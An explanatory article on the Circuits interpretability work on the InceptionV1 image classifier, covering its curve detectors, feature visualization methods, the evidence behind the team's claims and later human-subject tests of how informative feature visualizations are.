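# Circuits in Vision Networks: Understanding Trained Models Neuron by Neuron

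## The network, the research team and the three claims

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Between 2018 and 2021, a small team at the AI company OpenAI, led by Chris Olah, tried to work out what the individual neurons in one image-recognition network, InceptionV1, respond to and what the weights between them compute. They published the results in a series of articles called "Circuits", which gave the approach its name.

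Olah, Cammarata and colleagues opened the circuits research with the essay *Zoom In* (2020). They observed that most interpretability work aims for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, and asked what would happen if researchers instead spent thousands of hours tracing single neurons and their connections, as a cell biologist or neuroscientist might.

### How an image classifier works

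An image classifier gives a picture a label from a fixed list. InceptionV1's list has 1,000 labels and comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives "carbonara", "snorkel" and "frying pan" as examples. Nobody writes rules for telling these apart. The network starts with random weights, and a training procedure adjusts them a little at a time to make the correct labels more likely on the training pictures. *Modern ConvNet Architectures* (Guerzhoy, 2016) puts the number of training pictures at about one million. Training produces several million weights that together classify images, but no explanation of how they do it.

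The network receives a colour picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Its basic operation is the convolution, which slides a small window of weights across a grid. With a 3×3 window, the network starts at one corner, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it and adds up the nine products. It then moves the window one step and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole grid. The sums form a new grid. If the window's left column holds −1s, its middle column 0s and its right column +1s, the products cancel to zero over a patch of even brightness, but their sum is large over a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right. This window therefore detects one kind of vertical edge anywhere in the picture. When a layer receives several grids, the window has separate weights for each, and the network adds all the products into one sum.

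A second step follows. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves the positive ones alone. An edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right would give our example window a negative sum, and the ReLU turns that into silence. Without some such step there would be no point in stacking layers, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. Both steps together give the output of neuron *j* at position (*x*, *y*):

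a_j(x, y) = max(0, b_j + Σ_i Σ_(u,v) w_ji(u, v) · a_i(x + u, y + v))

Here a_i is the grid that neuron *i* of the previous layer produced, w_ji is the window of weights from *i* to *j*, the offsets (*u*, *v*) run over the window, and b_j is a constant that training also sets.

In the Circuits articles, "neuron" (also "unit" or "channel") means a whole output grid together with the single set of weights that produced it. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs at a given position. Its receptive field is the part of the picture that can influence that number. Receptive fields widen with depth because each value in a layer is computed from a window of the previous layer's values, which were themselves computed from windows.

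### The layout of InceptionV1

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the network in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). Under the name GoogLeNet, it won the 2014 ImageNet competition. Its top-5 error was about 6.67%, according to *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019), which means the right label was missing from its five best guesses for roughly one picture in fifteen. The designers wanted an accurate network that needed little computation, and did not set out to make it easy to interpret. They limited it to 1.5 billion multiplications and additions per picture and used a twelfth as many parameters as the network that had won two years earlier.

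The network takes pictures of 224×224 pixels. Its main layers, with the names that the Circuits articles use and the sizes that Szegedy and colleagues give, are these:

| Layer | Grid | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56×56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 56×56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, mixed4b, mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 each |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 |
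| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 |

The grids shrink because pooling steps between some layers keep only the largest value in each small window. After mixed5b, the network averages each neuron's grid to one number, forms a weighted sum of those numbers for each of the 1,000 labels, and converts the sums into probabilities.

Each of the nine "mixed" layers is an Inception module, a set of four branches that process the same input in parallel. One branch applies a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the neurons at a single position. Another applies a 3×3 convolution, a third applies a 5×5 convolution, and the last pools its input first. The module stacks the four outputs, so mixed3a's 256 neurons are 64 from the 1×1 branch, 128 from the 3×3 branch, 32 from the 5×5 branch and 32 from the pooling branch.

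Large convolution windows require many weights, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches begin with a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. In mixed3a's 5×5 branch, it reduces 192 channels to 16. A direct 5×5 convolution from 192 channels to 32 would need 153,600 weights, while going through 16 channels first needs 15,872. This makes the weights harder to interpret, because the neurons in one layer connect to those in the next through an intermediate layer with fewer channels.

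The whole network has about 6.8 million weights, according to Szegedy and colleagues. The Circuits team usually put the number of neurons at about 10,000. The rows of the table add up to only 5,808, so the team's figure presumably also includes the squeezed channels inside the modules and the units of the classifiers. Either way, a handful of people could hope to go through all the neurons by hand. The first five layers, which the team called early vision, have 1,056 neurons.

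### The team and the Circuits thread

Olah first tried to explain neurons by their weights in 2018, and he built several of the tools that made this practical. Gabriel Goh extended the work and found the first "motif", a recurring pattern of connections. Nick Cammarata then traced much larger circuits and carried out the project's most detailed study of neurons, on the curve detectors, which fire at curved lines. Ludwig Schubert analysed another group of neurons in depth, and Michael Petrov and Shan Carter built much of the software. The researchers called themselves the Clarity team.

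Olah presented the main ideas in a keynote at a visualization workshop in 2019. *Zoom In* followed on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online machine-learning journal that Olah edited and that no longer publishes. Distill ran the series as a "thread" of short articles on single circuits or small groups of neurons. The articles came out at an earlier stage than a normal paper, with invited criticism from people in neighbouring fields. Anyone could join the discussion in a public Slack channel. In his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah counted more than 300 members, about 20 of them active. He also counted about ten researchers from several institutions with their own circuits projects.

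The thread ran to nine articles, the last published in 2021. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021), one of the later articles, illustrates the format. It describes how related neurons gather in the same branch of a network, and is followed by a comment from Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh. They were struck that the branches specialized without anyone designing them to, whereas many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanism.

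OpenAI also published Microscope, a website with visualizations of every neuron in several vision networks. Readers can look up neuron 447 of mixed4c, along with a wheel detector and a window detector one layer earlier, to check the claim that it detects cars and draws on those two neurons. Researchers still study InceptionV1. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) re-examines the branches of mixed4a to mixed4e with a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features.

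### The three claims

Olah and colleagues built their essay on three claims, which they labelled speculative:

1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions."
2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits."
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

The team added to the first two claims that researchers can study and understand features and circuits rigorously. They meant all three claims both as empirical statements about networks and as advice on how to think about networks. Such advice may be useful even where the statement behind it is false.

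The team uses "feature" to mean something that assigns one number to each input. The first claim is mainly that these numbers typically track a property a person can describe, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. A "direction" is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If the activations are a₁ to aₙ, the direction with weights v₁ to vₙ has the value v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ. A single neuron is the simplest case, with one weight equal to 1 and the rest 0. The team mostly studied single neurons, and considered other directions chiefly because some neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

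Researchers disagreed about this claim in 2020. Some thought it almost trivial that meaningful neurons exist. Others held that image networks respond mainly to texture and local patterns, and that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistakes. Olah and colleagues based their view of the typical neuron on thousands of hours spent looking at neurons. According to Olah's slides from the same year, the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, they understood roughly a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network. Their claim about the typical neuron therefore went well beyond the neurons they had explained, and the team itself judged which neurons it understood.

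The second claim is about circuits. In a diagram that shows features as dots and weights as lines between them, a circuit is a piece of the diagram, often with fewer than a dozen features. In a convolutional network, the line between two neurons represents a small grid of weights. When the earlier neuron fires at a given offset, it excites the later one if the entry for that offset is positive and inhibits it if the entry is negative. If the dots are directions n₁ and n₂ instead of single neurons, the weight between them is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where *W* is the matrix of weights between the two layers. Olah and colleagues maintained that once a researcher knows what the features at both ends detect, the researcher can read the weights as the steps of an algorithm. The second claim therefore depends on the first. Olah's slides divide the work into two steps, understanding the neurons correctly and then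 understanding the weights that connect them, and a researcher who misunderstands a neuron in the first step will misread every weight attached to it in the second.

The research team had the least evidence for the third claim, universality, and called it anecdotal. They did not think the research would fail if the claim proved false, but its value would change. If the same features appear in every network, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on each new network. Otherwise, they would have to study every important network from scratch.

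The three claims follow the form of three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. He held that the cell is the unit of structure and organization in living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. Both ideas survive in modern biology. His third claim, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues drew the lesson that a strong claim can be worth making even if it may turn out false. The lesson is fair, but cell theory is an example chosen with hindsight from a science that succeeded.

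### Small statements that can be wrong

Olah and colleagues thought that interpretability researchers had not agreed on how to judge such work. They compared the field to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, where researchers share neither objects of study nor standards of evidence. To fix this, researchers from deep learning tended to want a benchmark that scores interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction tended to want user studies. Both approaches test whether a method is useful but don't establish whether its findings are true.

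*Zoom In* proposed a third standard, that of natural science. Researchers should study a trained network as they would an organism, and make claims about it that an experiment could refute. Precise, correct claims are hard to make about a whole network but easier to make about a circuit of five neurons. Someone who understands such a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In a similar test from Olah's slides, the team removed a neuron that detects right-facing animal heads with necks, and the network misclassified animals that faced right. This result is better evidence than a picture that looks convincing, because the prediction could have failed. But it shows only that the neuron matters in those cases, and the neuron may do other things as well.

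This kind of rigour limits scope. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020, but hoped that with enough effort researchers might break statements about a network's behaviour down into statements about its circuits. Even for the curve detectors, their best case, they reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Correct statements about small parts of a network explain the whole only if whatever they leave out has little combined effect.

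They also responded to the complaint that this kind of work is too qualitative to count as science. They pointed out that microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell, and that the discovery of cells was itself a qualitative result. The complaint has lasted, and Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field are still used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

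### The comparison with neuroscience

The team borrowed many standard methods from visual neuroscience. To find out what a neuron does, they collected the photographs that excite it most, drew artificial test images, and plotted tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes as one property of the stimulus, such as its angle, varies. They credited the vision scientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves and on the importance of studying neurons in families. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses the phrase "digital neuroscience" for the prospect of reading and perhaps rewriting the "digital brains" of AI systems.

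In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah, who disclaimed any real knowledge of neuroscience, listed six ways in which a network is easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of images without noise, and the neurons will be the same when they return to them. They can see every connection and its strength, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. They can synthesize an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, a technique called feature visualization. They can switch off any neuron or change any single weight. Everyone can also work on the identical network, so one researcher can build on another's finding about, for example, neuron 447 of mixed4c.

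The remaining advantage is that a convolution reuses its weights at every position, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah compared about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, with about 1,000 in InceptionV1's early vision. The brain's total includes separate neurons for each place in the visual field, whereas the network's total counts each neuron once for all positions. Counting each one separately at every position on its grid gives about 2.2 million neurons in the first five layers, still far fewer than in V1. Because the positions share weights, only 1,056 of these are distinct.

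Olah was still making this argument in 2026 at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), one attendee's account, he told the audience that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers cannot understand the models, they probably cannot understand the brain either. A hostile question drew applause. The attendee agreed with both of Olah's points but thought he had misjudged his listeners, many of whom stayed in neuroscience because they care about animals and brains.

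A deeper difficulty is that the borrowed tools may not be very good. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argued that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their common analysis methods find what they are looking for, and proposed testing the methods on artificial networks. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, argues that in the worst case, the number of experiments needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons, because researchers may have to silence them in every combination. The 64 neurons in InceptionV1's first layer alone have more than 10¹⁹ combinations. Even with complete access to the weights, researchers who silence or stimulate neurons can attribute a function to a part of the network that is not responsible for it. The worst case may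 not be typical, though, and Olah and colleagues reported that the circuits they examined were far more orderly than they had expected.

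## Finding out what a neuron responds to

The team applied these methods most thoroughly to the ten curve detectors of mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Each responds most strongly to curves at a different angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels. The team referred to neurons by layer and number, so 3b:379 is neuron 379 of mixed3b.

Researchers chose to study curves because they fall between edges, which researchers widely agree that image networks detect, and ears or cars, which sceptics doubted that networks detect. Curves are also easy to draw, which allows controlled experiments. Nobody trained InceptionV1 to find curves, so any curve detectors are a by-product of learning to label pictures.

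"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and the team distinguished four claims:

- Causality: the curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and regardless of colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the neuron has no meaningful second function.
- Family: the ten neurons detect the same thing at different angles, and together they cover the full circle.

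Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons are curve detectors. Three are based on the weights, and four on how the neurons behave, as shown by feature visualization, dataset examples, synthetic stimuli and joint tuning curves.

### Feature visualization

The obvious way to find out what a neuron detects is to look at the photographs that activate it most. For 3b:379, many of those photographs show clocks. A clock has a curved rim, hands, numerals and a dial, and we can't tell from the photographs alone which of these the neuron responds to. Olah gave the example of 4b:409, whose top photographs show dog heads. That neuron might respond to the whole head, the snout alone, or a fur texture that only heads have.

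Feature visualization avoids the problem by building an image from nothing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described the version that the team relied on. A neuron's activation is a differentiable function of the pixels, which means that calculus gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The procedure starts from random noise, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

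I ← I + η · ∂a_j(I)/∂I

Here *I* is the image, a_j(I) is the activation of neuron *j*, and η is the step size. Training uses the same kind of calculation but changes the weights instead of the image.

On its own, this method produces images full of fine-grained noise that excite the neuron strongly but look nothing like photographs. Researchers therefore add regularization, a constraint that favours more natural images. They can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, but this suppresses genuine edges along with the noise. They can shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these small changes keep getting stronger. Or they can train a second network on real photographs and search only among images that this network can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it unclear which parts come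 from the neuron and which from the second network.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted, rotated and rescaled the image at random, by up to 16 pixels, 5 degrees and 5% respectively. They reduced the noise further by representing the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels. They ran the procedure for 2,560 steps.

A single image may display only one of several things that excite a neuron. The remedy is to optimize several images at once and reward them for being different. With images I₁ to Iₙ, the procedure maximizes

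Σ_k [a_j(I_k) − λR(I_k)] − μ Σ_k Σ_(l≠k) cos(G_k, G_l)

*R* is a penalty that keeps the images natural, and λ and μ set how much each part counts. Random movements do the same job as *R* without a separate penalty. The last sum is the diversity term. G_k is a table that summarizes the texture of image *k*. Each entry is for two neurons of a layer and equals the product of their activations, summed over all positions. The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions, so similar images lower the total.

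The team got curves every time it ran the procedure on a curve detector, with or without the diversity term. If 3b:379 had been responding to numerals or clock hands instead, they should have appeared in the images. Olah and colleagues took the curves as proof of a causal link, because the procedure adds something to the image only if it makes the neuron fire more. The argument is good, but it establishes only that a curve is enough to excite the neuron, not that the curve is what excited it in any given photograph.

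In the synthesized images, the colours on the two sides of the curve also contrasted sharply, and short strokes stuck out from the curve at right angles, an effect the team called combing. Combing appears in curve detectors from many networks, and the team offered several explanations without favouring any. One is that curved objects often have such strokes, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around the rim of a clock. The strokes might also help the network detect fur, or they might be a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector. If the clock marks do add to the response, they help explain why clocks appear among the top photographs, and "curve" is a slightly incomplete description of what these neurons detect.

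Outside researchers have since tested how much people learn about a neuron from such images. The technique also has limits that its designers pointed out. Pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. More seriously, optimization finds only extremes. If a neuron responded most strongly to curves and weakly to something else, the procedure would never find the second thing.

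### Dataset examples and the study of 3b:379

To examine the weaker responses, the team recorded how 3b:379 reacts across ImageNet. The weighted sum that enters its ReLU averages about −200, so the neuron is usually far from firing. It fires in 11% of cases, and among these, stronger activations are exponentially rarer.

The team then randomly sampled images from every level of this range, including the negative sums that the ReLU sets to zero. The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the feature visualization. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat, at the wrong angle or broken in some way. Sums near zero mostly came from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The most negative sums came from curves even further from that orientation.

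Sampling from a neuron's whole activation range has become standard advice, because the top examples alone can make the neuron look more selective than it is. For instance, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into ten equal intervals and sampled from each.

These samples didn't solve the clock problem, because one number per image doesn't show which part of the image produced it. The team therefore used attribution, which divides a neuron's response among its inputs. They multiplied each activation in mixed3a by the corresponding weight to 3b:379, then synthesized an image to represent the resulting pattern. These images highlighted the curves in the photographs, including those in the clocks. Attribution fills the gap that feature visualization left in the case for causality, but imperfectly. The curve detectors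 sit behind one of the narrow intermediate layers, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that multiplying out the weights on either side of it ignores one ReLU.

Cammarata next sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The team had drawn a fixed number of images from each band of activation, 100 units wide, so that rare strong responses were as well represented as common weak ones. He used four classes:

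| Class | What the image contains |
|---|---|
| Curve | A curve at about the angle in the feature visualization, across most of the image's width |
| Imperfect curve | A similar curve with at least one clear defect, such as flatness, a corner or a slightly wrong angle |
| Unrelated | No curve |
| Opposing curve | A curve more than 45 degrees away from the angle in the feature visualization |

The classes matched the activations well. Nearly all images with high activations were curves, and opposing curves clustered at the negative end. The match was much less clear at low activations, where many images that made the neuron fire were in the "unrelated" class.

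The team explained many of these as labelling errors. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. When the team computed attributions for the disputed images, it found subtle curves in many of them, and it suggested that the neuron was better at spotting curves than the person checking it. That may be true, but the attribution images are weak evidence against the labels. They show the features in mixed3a that feed into 3b:379, which are mainly simpler curve and line detectors, so they will tend to contain curves whatever the photograph shows.

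Another weakness is that Cammarata, an author of the study, labelled the images alone, and nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. Hiding the activations kept him from adjusting a label to fit the neuron's response, but he still knew the hypothesis, and his class definitions referred to the neuron's feature visualization. Because of the manual work involved, the team labelled images for only one of the ten neurons and assumed that the others behave similarly.

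### What the 55% figure measures

Researchers usually grade a detector by its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall, the share of real cases that it detects. The team decided against plotting precision against recall because clear curves are rare and the neuron is silent or nearly silent in most cases, so even a small rate of labelling errors in those cases would overwhelm the result. If one image in 1,000 contained a clear curve at the right angle, and the labeller mistakenly saw one in 1% of the rest, the labels would contain about ten false curves for every real one, and a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of 9%.

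Simply counting cases had its own problem. Strong activations are so rare that they are invisible on a plot of how often each level occurs, and most images labelled as curves fell where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. The team therefore measured each activation level's "contribution to expected value", meaning its contribution to the neuron's average activation. If p(a) is the share of cases with activation *a*, that contribution is a · p(a). If q_c(a) is the share of the images at that level that belong to class *c*, the class as a whole accounts for

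Σ_a a · p(a) · q_c(a) / Σ_a a · p(a)

of the average. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55%.

This measure is a form of precision in which stronger activations count for more. This makes sense because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so a strong activation changes the result more than a weak one. The team considered the measure conservative because pooling drops weaker activations, which makes strong ones matter even more than the measure reflects.

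But it doesn't account for curves that the neuron misses. These produce an activation of zero and add nothing to the sum, so the 55% would be the same whether the neuron missed no curves or most of them. It also can't reveal that a label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires only at cats and dogs. If researchers look only at the images that excite it, "animal" scores as well as "pet", because all those images show an animal. By the same reasoning, "contains a line or an edge" would presumably score higher for 3b:379 than "contains a curve".

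Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures and found only five that reliably penalize both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. Two of the five, F1 and intersection over union, count missed cases, so they would have been affected by the same labelling errors that led the team to avoid recall. The team's choice was reasonable given its labels, but a few more labellers would have improved the study more than any other measure would have.

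The figure is modest, since 45% of the neuron's average activation came from images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated or as opposing curves. The team attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. If they were right, the neuron is nearly pure, but if they were wrong about much of the 45%, it also responds weakly to many things that aren't curves. Olah and colleagues concluded only that any other stimuli that excite curve detectors "are rare or cause weaker activations". The evidence for purity is convincing for strong activations, where feature visualization, the photographs and the labels all agree, but purity remains a plausible assumption for weak activations, which are by far the most common.

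### Drawn curves

Photographs aren't labelled with the angle and radius of the curves in them, and clear curves are uncommon. To find out whether the neurons respond to curves in general, the team drew its own curves, modelling the tests on experiments with curve-detecting neurons in animals. AI researchers still make their own test images. *IRIS* (2026) tests how vision transformers, a newer type of image network, encode orientation, using striped patches generated by a formula that sets their exact angle, spacing and position.

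The team varied the curves' orientation and curvature together and plotted each neuron's response as a heat map. Some of the drawings excited the neurons to 24 standard deviations above their average over the dataset. This comparison somewhat inflates the response, because most images in the dataset leave the neurons inactive. Still, the neurons responded very strongly to a bare curve on a plain background, with no clock, wheel or fur in the image. The experiment also needs no labeller, because the researchers know the angle and radius of every curve they draw.

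The strong responses form a triangle on the heat map because a neuron responds to tightly bent curves over a wide range of orientations and to flat curves over a narrow one. The more a curve bends, the more likely it is that some part of it has the right orientation, since a full circle contains arcs at every orientation and a straight line contains none.

The neurons also respond somewhat to straight edges at the right angle, so they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the team used drawings of corners. The response rose when either arm of the corner lined up with the curve that the neuron detects, and it was highest when the whole corner most resembled that curve. When the team rounded the corner off in stages, the peak response rose at every stage. The neurons therefore have a graded response to curvature itself, and they respond to a corner because it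 is roughly curved. This is the best evidence that "curve" isn't too broad a label; the 55% figure was not evidence of this. Further drawings with colour and filled shapes confirmed that colour and fill matter little.

The heat maps also show thin streaks running through the triangles, where a change in the drawing that a person can barely see shifts the activation by several standard deviations. The team concluded that curve detectors are fragile, and found the same weakness in edge detectors as early as conv2d1. These swings appeared when the team varied only two properties of the drawing. An image has many thousands of pixels, so someone who deliberately searched for small changes that silence a curve detector would probably find much larger swings. The claim of generality therefore holds for curves as a class, but not reliably for each individual curve.

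Researchers have to suspect that a neuron detects curves before they draw curves to test it. The heat maps confirm and refine a hypothesis that came from the photographs and the feature visualizations, but they contain no information about shapes that the team didn't think to draw. Artificial stimuli in neuroscience are limited in the same way. *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, a 2025 review of retina research, observes that such stimuli vary in only one or two properties, and that it is much harder to infer what a neuron detects from its responses to complex scenes. Drawn curves are also useful for comparing detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand and used drawn curves to check that these detectors approximated the real ones.

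### Tuning curves and the gaps between the neurons

A flat tuning curve means that the neuron's response does not depend on the property in question, and a peak means that it is selective. To plot a joint tuning curve for the curve detectors, the team started with photographs that excite one of the neurons, rotated them step by step, and recorded the response of the whole group. Each neuron's response rose and fell smoothly around one angle, and as one neuron stopped firing, another began.

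As a photograph that excites one of the ten neurons rotates, it excites the others in turn, so they must be responding to much the same thing in it. None of the earlier tests could establish this, because ten neurons might each respond to curves and still detect ten different things, such as the rims of cups, the tops of heads and the edges of wheels. The photographs are natural images, so the pattern can't be an artefact of simple line drawings.

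To compare whole groups of neurons, the team also drew the plot as a circle, with the angle of the curve running around it and the strength of the response shown as distance from the centre. This radial tuning curve showed how curve detection changes through the network. Early curve detectors in conv2d2, and those in mixed3a, respond to curves at one angle and more weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. These "echoes" are gone in mixed3b. In mixed4a the neurons no longer seem to detect curves in themselves. The photographs show that one of them, 4a:406, fires at the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, though without the photographs it looks like a curve detector with unexplained extra responses at two other angles. The team acknowledged that at this depth, whether to call a neuron a curve detector or an object detector is partly a matter of judgement.

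Researchers still use radial tuning curves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) presents them for curve detectors in vision transformers. For each angle, the plot shows the highest response over all positions and curvatures. Taking the maximum makes the plot cleaner, but it hides the kind of fragility that appeared as streaks in the InceptionV1 heat maps.

For mixed3b, the radial plot contradicts part of the family claim. It has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where none of the ten neurons responds strongly. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, and if they all behaved like 3b:379, which stops firing at roughly 45 degrees from its best angle, their ranges would overlap everywhere. So the gaps must come mainly from uneven spacing. The team thought that "double curve" detectors, other neurons that each respond to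 curves at two quite different angles, helped fill the gaps. But they are a poor substitute for dedicated detectors, because a double curve detector's firing can't by itself indicate which of its two angles is present.

Four years later, Gorton repeated the tests with drawn curves and radial plots. She first had to correct a widely used copy of InceptionV1, because small errors in one type of layer had significantly changed the network's behavior. In the corrected copy, the family of ten curve detectors matched the team's description, including the gaps between the angles they covered. She also found that combinations of neurons detected curves at several of the missing angles.

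Individual curve detectors may not be the natural unit of description. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that InceptionV1 represents curves as one continuous shape in the layer's activation space, and that each curve detector responds to part of that shape. Cammarata, who did the original work on curve detectors, is a co-author. This account fits the smooth, overlapping bumps of the joint tuning curve. It also makes it less significant that there are ten curve detectors, because an orientation without its own neuron could still have a place on the continuous shape.

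## Independent tests of what feature visualizations show

Olah and colleagues took the curves in their synthesized images as proof that curves make the curve detectors fire. In 2020, researchers in Tübingen, Germany, began testing a separate question, whether other people can learn what a neuron does from such images. The five main studies are independent of the OpenAI team but not of one another, because Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel co-authored all of them.

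### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a design from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people respond to controlled stimuli. A participant sees reference images for one neuron of InceptionV1, typically the nine that activate it most and the nine that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the neuron strongly. Guessing is right half the time, so any score above 50% measures what the participant learned from the reference images.

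In the first experiment, ten people did the task with synthesized reference images, with photographs from ImageNet, and with no reference images. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesized images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthesized images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

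A second experiment with 23 people produced a wider gap, 72% versus 91%. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the scores fell to 64% and 73%. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Scores also did not differ significantly between randomly chosen neurons and neurons that the technique's designers had singled out as easy to interpret. This is some evidence that the neurons in published visualizations are not unusually easy to interpret, though a test with ten participants could easily miss a small effect.

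The synthesized images clearly contain information about the neurons. Surprisingly, ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, contained more. The task may partly explain this. Suppose a participant sees nine clocks as the top photographs for 3b:379 and wrongly concludes that the neuron detects clocks. If the next strongly activating photograph also shows a clock, the participant will choose correctly for the wrong reason. A synthesized image of a bare curve would not help the participant in this way. Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that photographs had an unfair advantage, and replied that interpretability is mainly about how networks behave on natural images. That is a good reply if the aim is to predict a neuron's response to photographs, but it doesn't settle which kind of image better identifies what causes the neuron to respond.

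### Covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell which parts of a photograph cause a neuron to activate. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and covered part of each with a plain square of 90×90 pixels, about a sixth of the picture. In one copy, the square covered the place where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, the place where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the neuron more strongly. If both copies show a dog, this requires knowing something more specific than that the neuron "has something to do with dogs", such as that it responds to the snout.

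The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected more than 12,000 answers. For reference, each person saw either synthesized images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or nothing.

Participants were right 67% of the time with synthesized images, 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of image, and 60% with no reference images. Simple rules that ignore the neuron did nearly as well as participants with reference images. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, beat the paid participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so carelessness can't explain the participants' low scores.

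A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the "utility" of an explanation as the improvement in people's predictions:

utility = P(correct | with explanation) − P(correct | without explanation)

By this measure, synthesized images added about 30 percentage points in the first Borowski experiment but only 7 in the covering task. The difference matters because the original argument for feature visualization was that it separates what causes a neuron to activate from what merely appears alongside it in photographs, and in the covering task it did this no better than photographs did.

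Performance varied widely around the average. Participants did little better than chance on most neurons but very well on a few, including one that apparently responds to a combination of yellow and black. The fixed-size squares were also crude, since they may cover only part of what excites a neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons at random from nine layers, so their result describes the typical neuron and is weak evidence about any particular family, such as the curve detectors.

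The circuits team's defence is that it never relied on visualizations alone. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already written in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The mixed condition of the covering task is a small test of this defence, and combining photographs with synthesized images did not help. But participants saw nine images and answered within about ten seconds. The defence works for the curve detectors, which the OpenAI researchers studied for much longer and with several other methods. It is weaker for the rest of the roughly 3,000 neurons they counted as understood, because none of those received as much scrutiny.

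### Larger and newer networks

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and there were reasons to hope that later networks would be easier to understand. Networks trained on more pictures make decisions more like people's. Larger networks have more neurons, so fewer of them might need to respond to several unrelated things.

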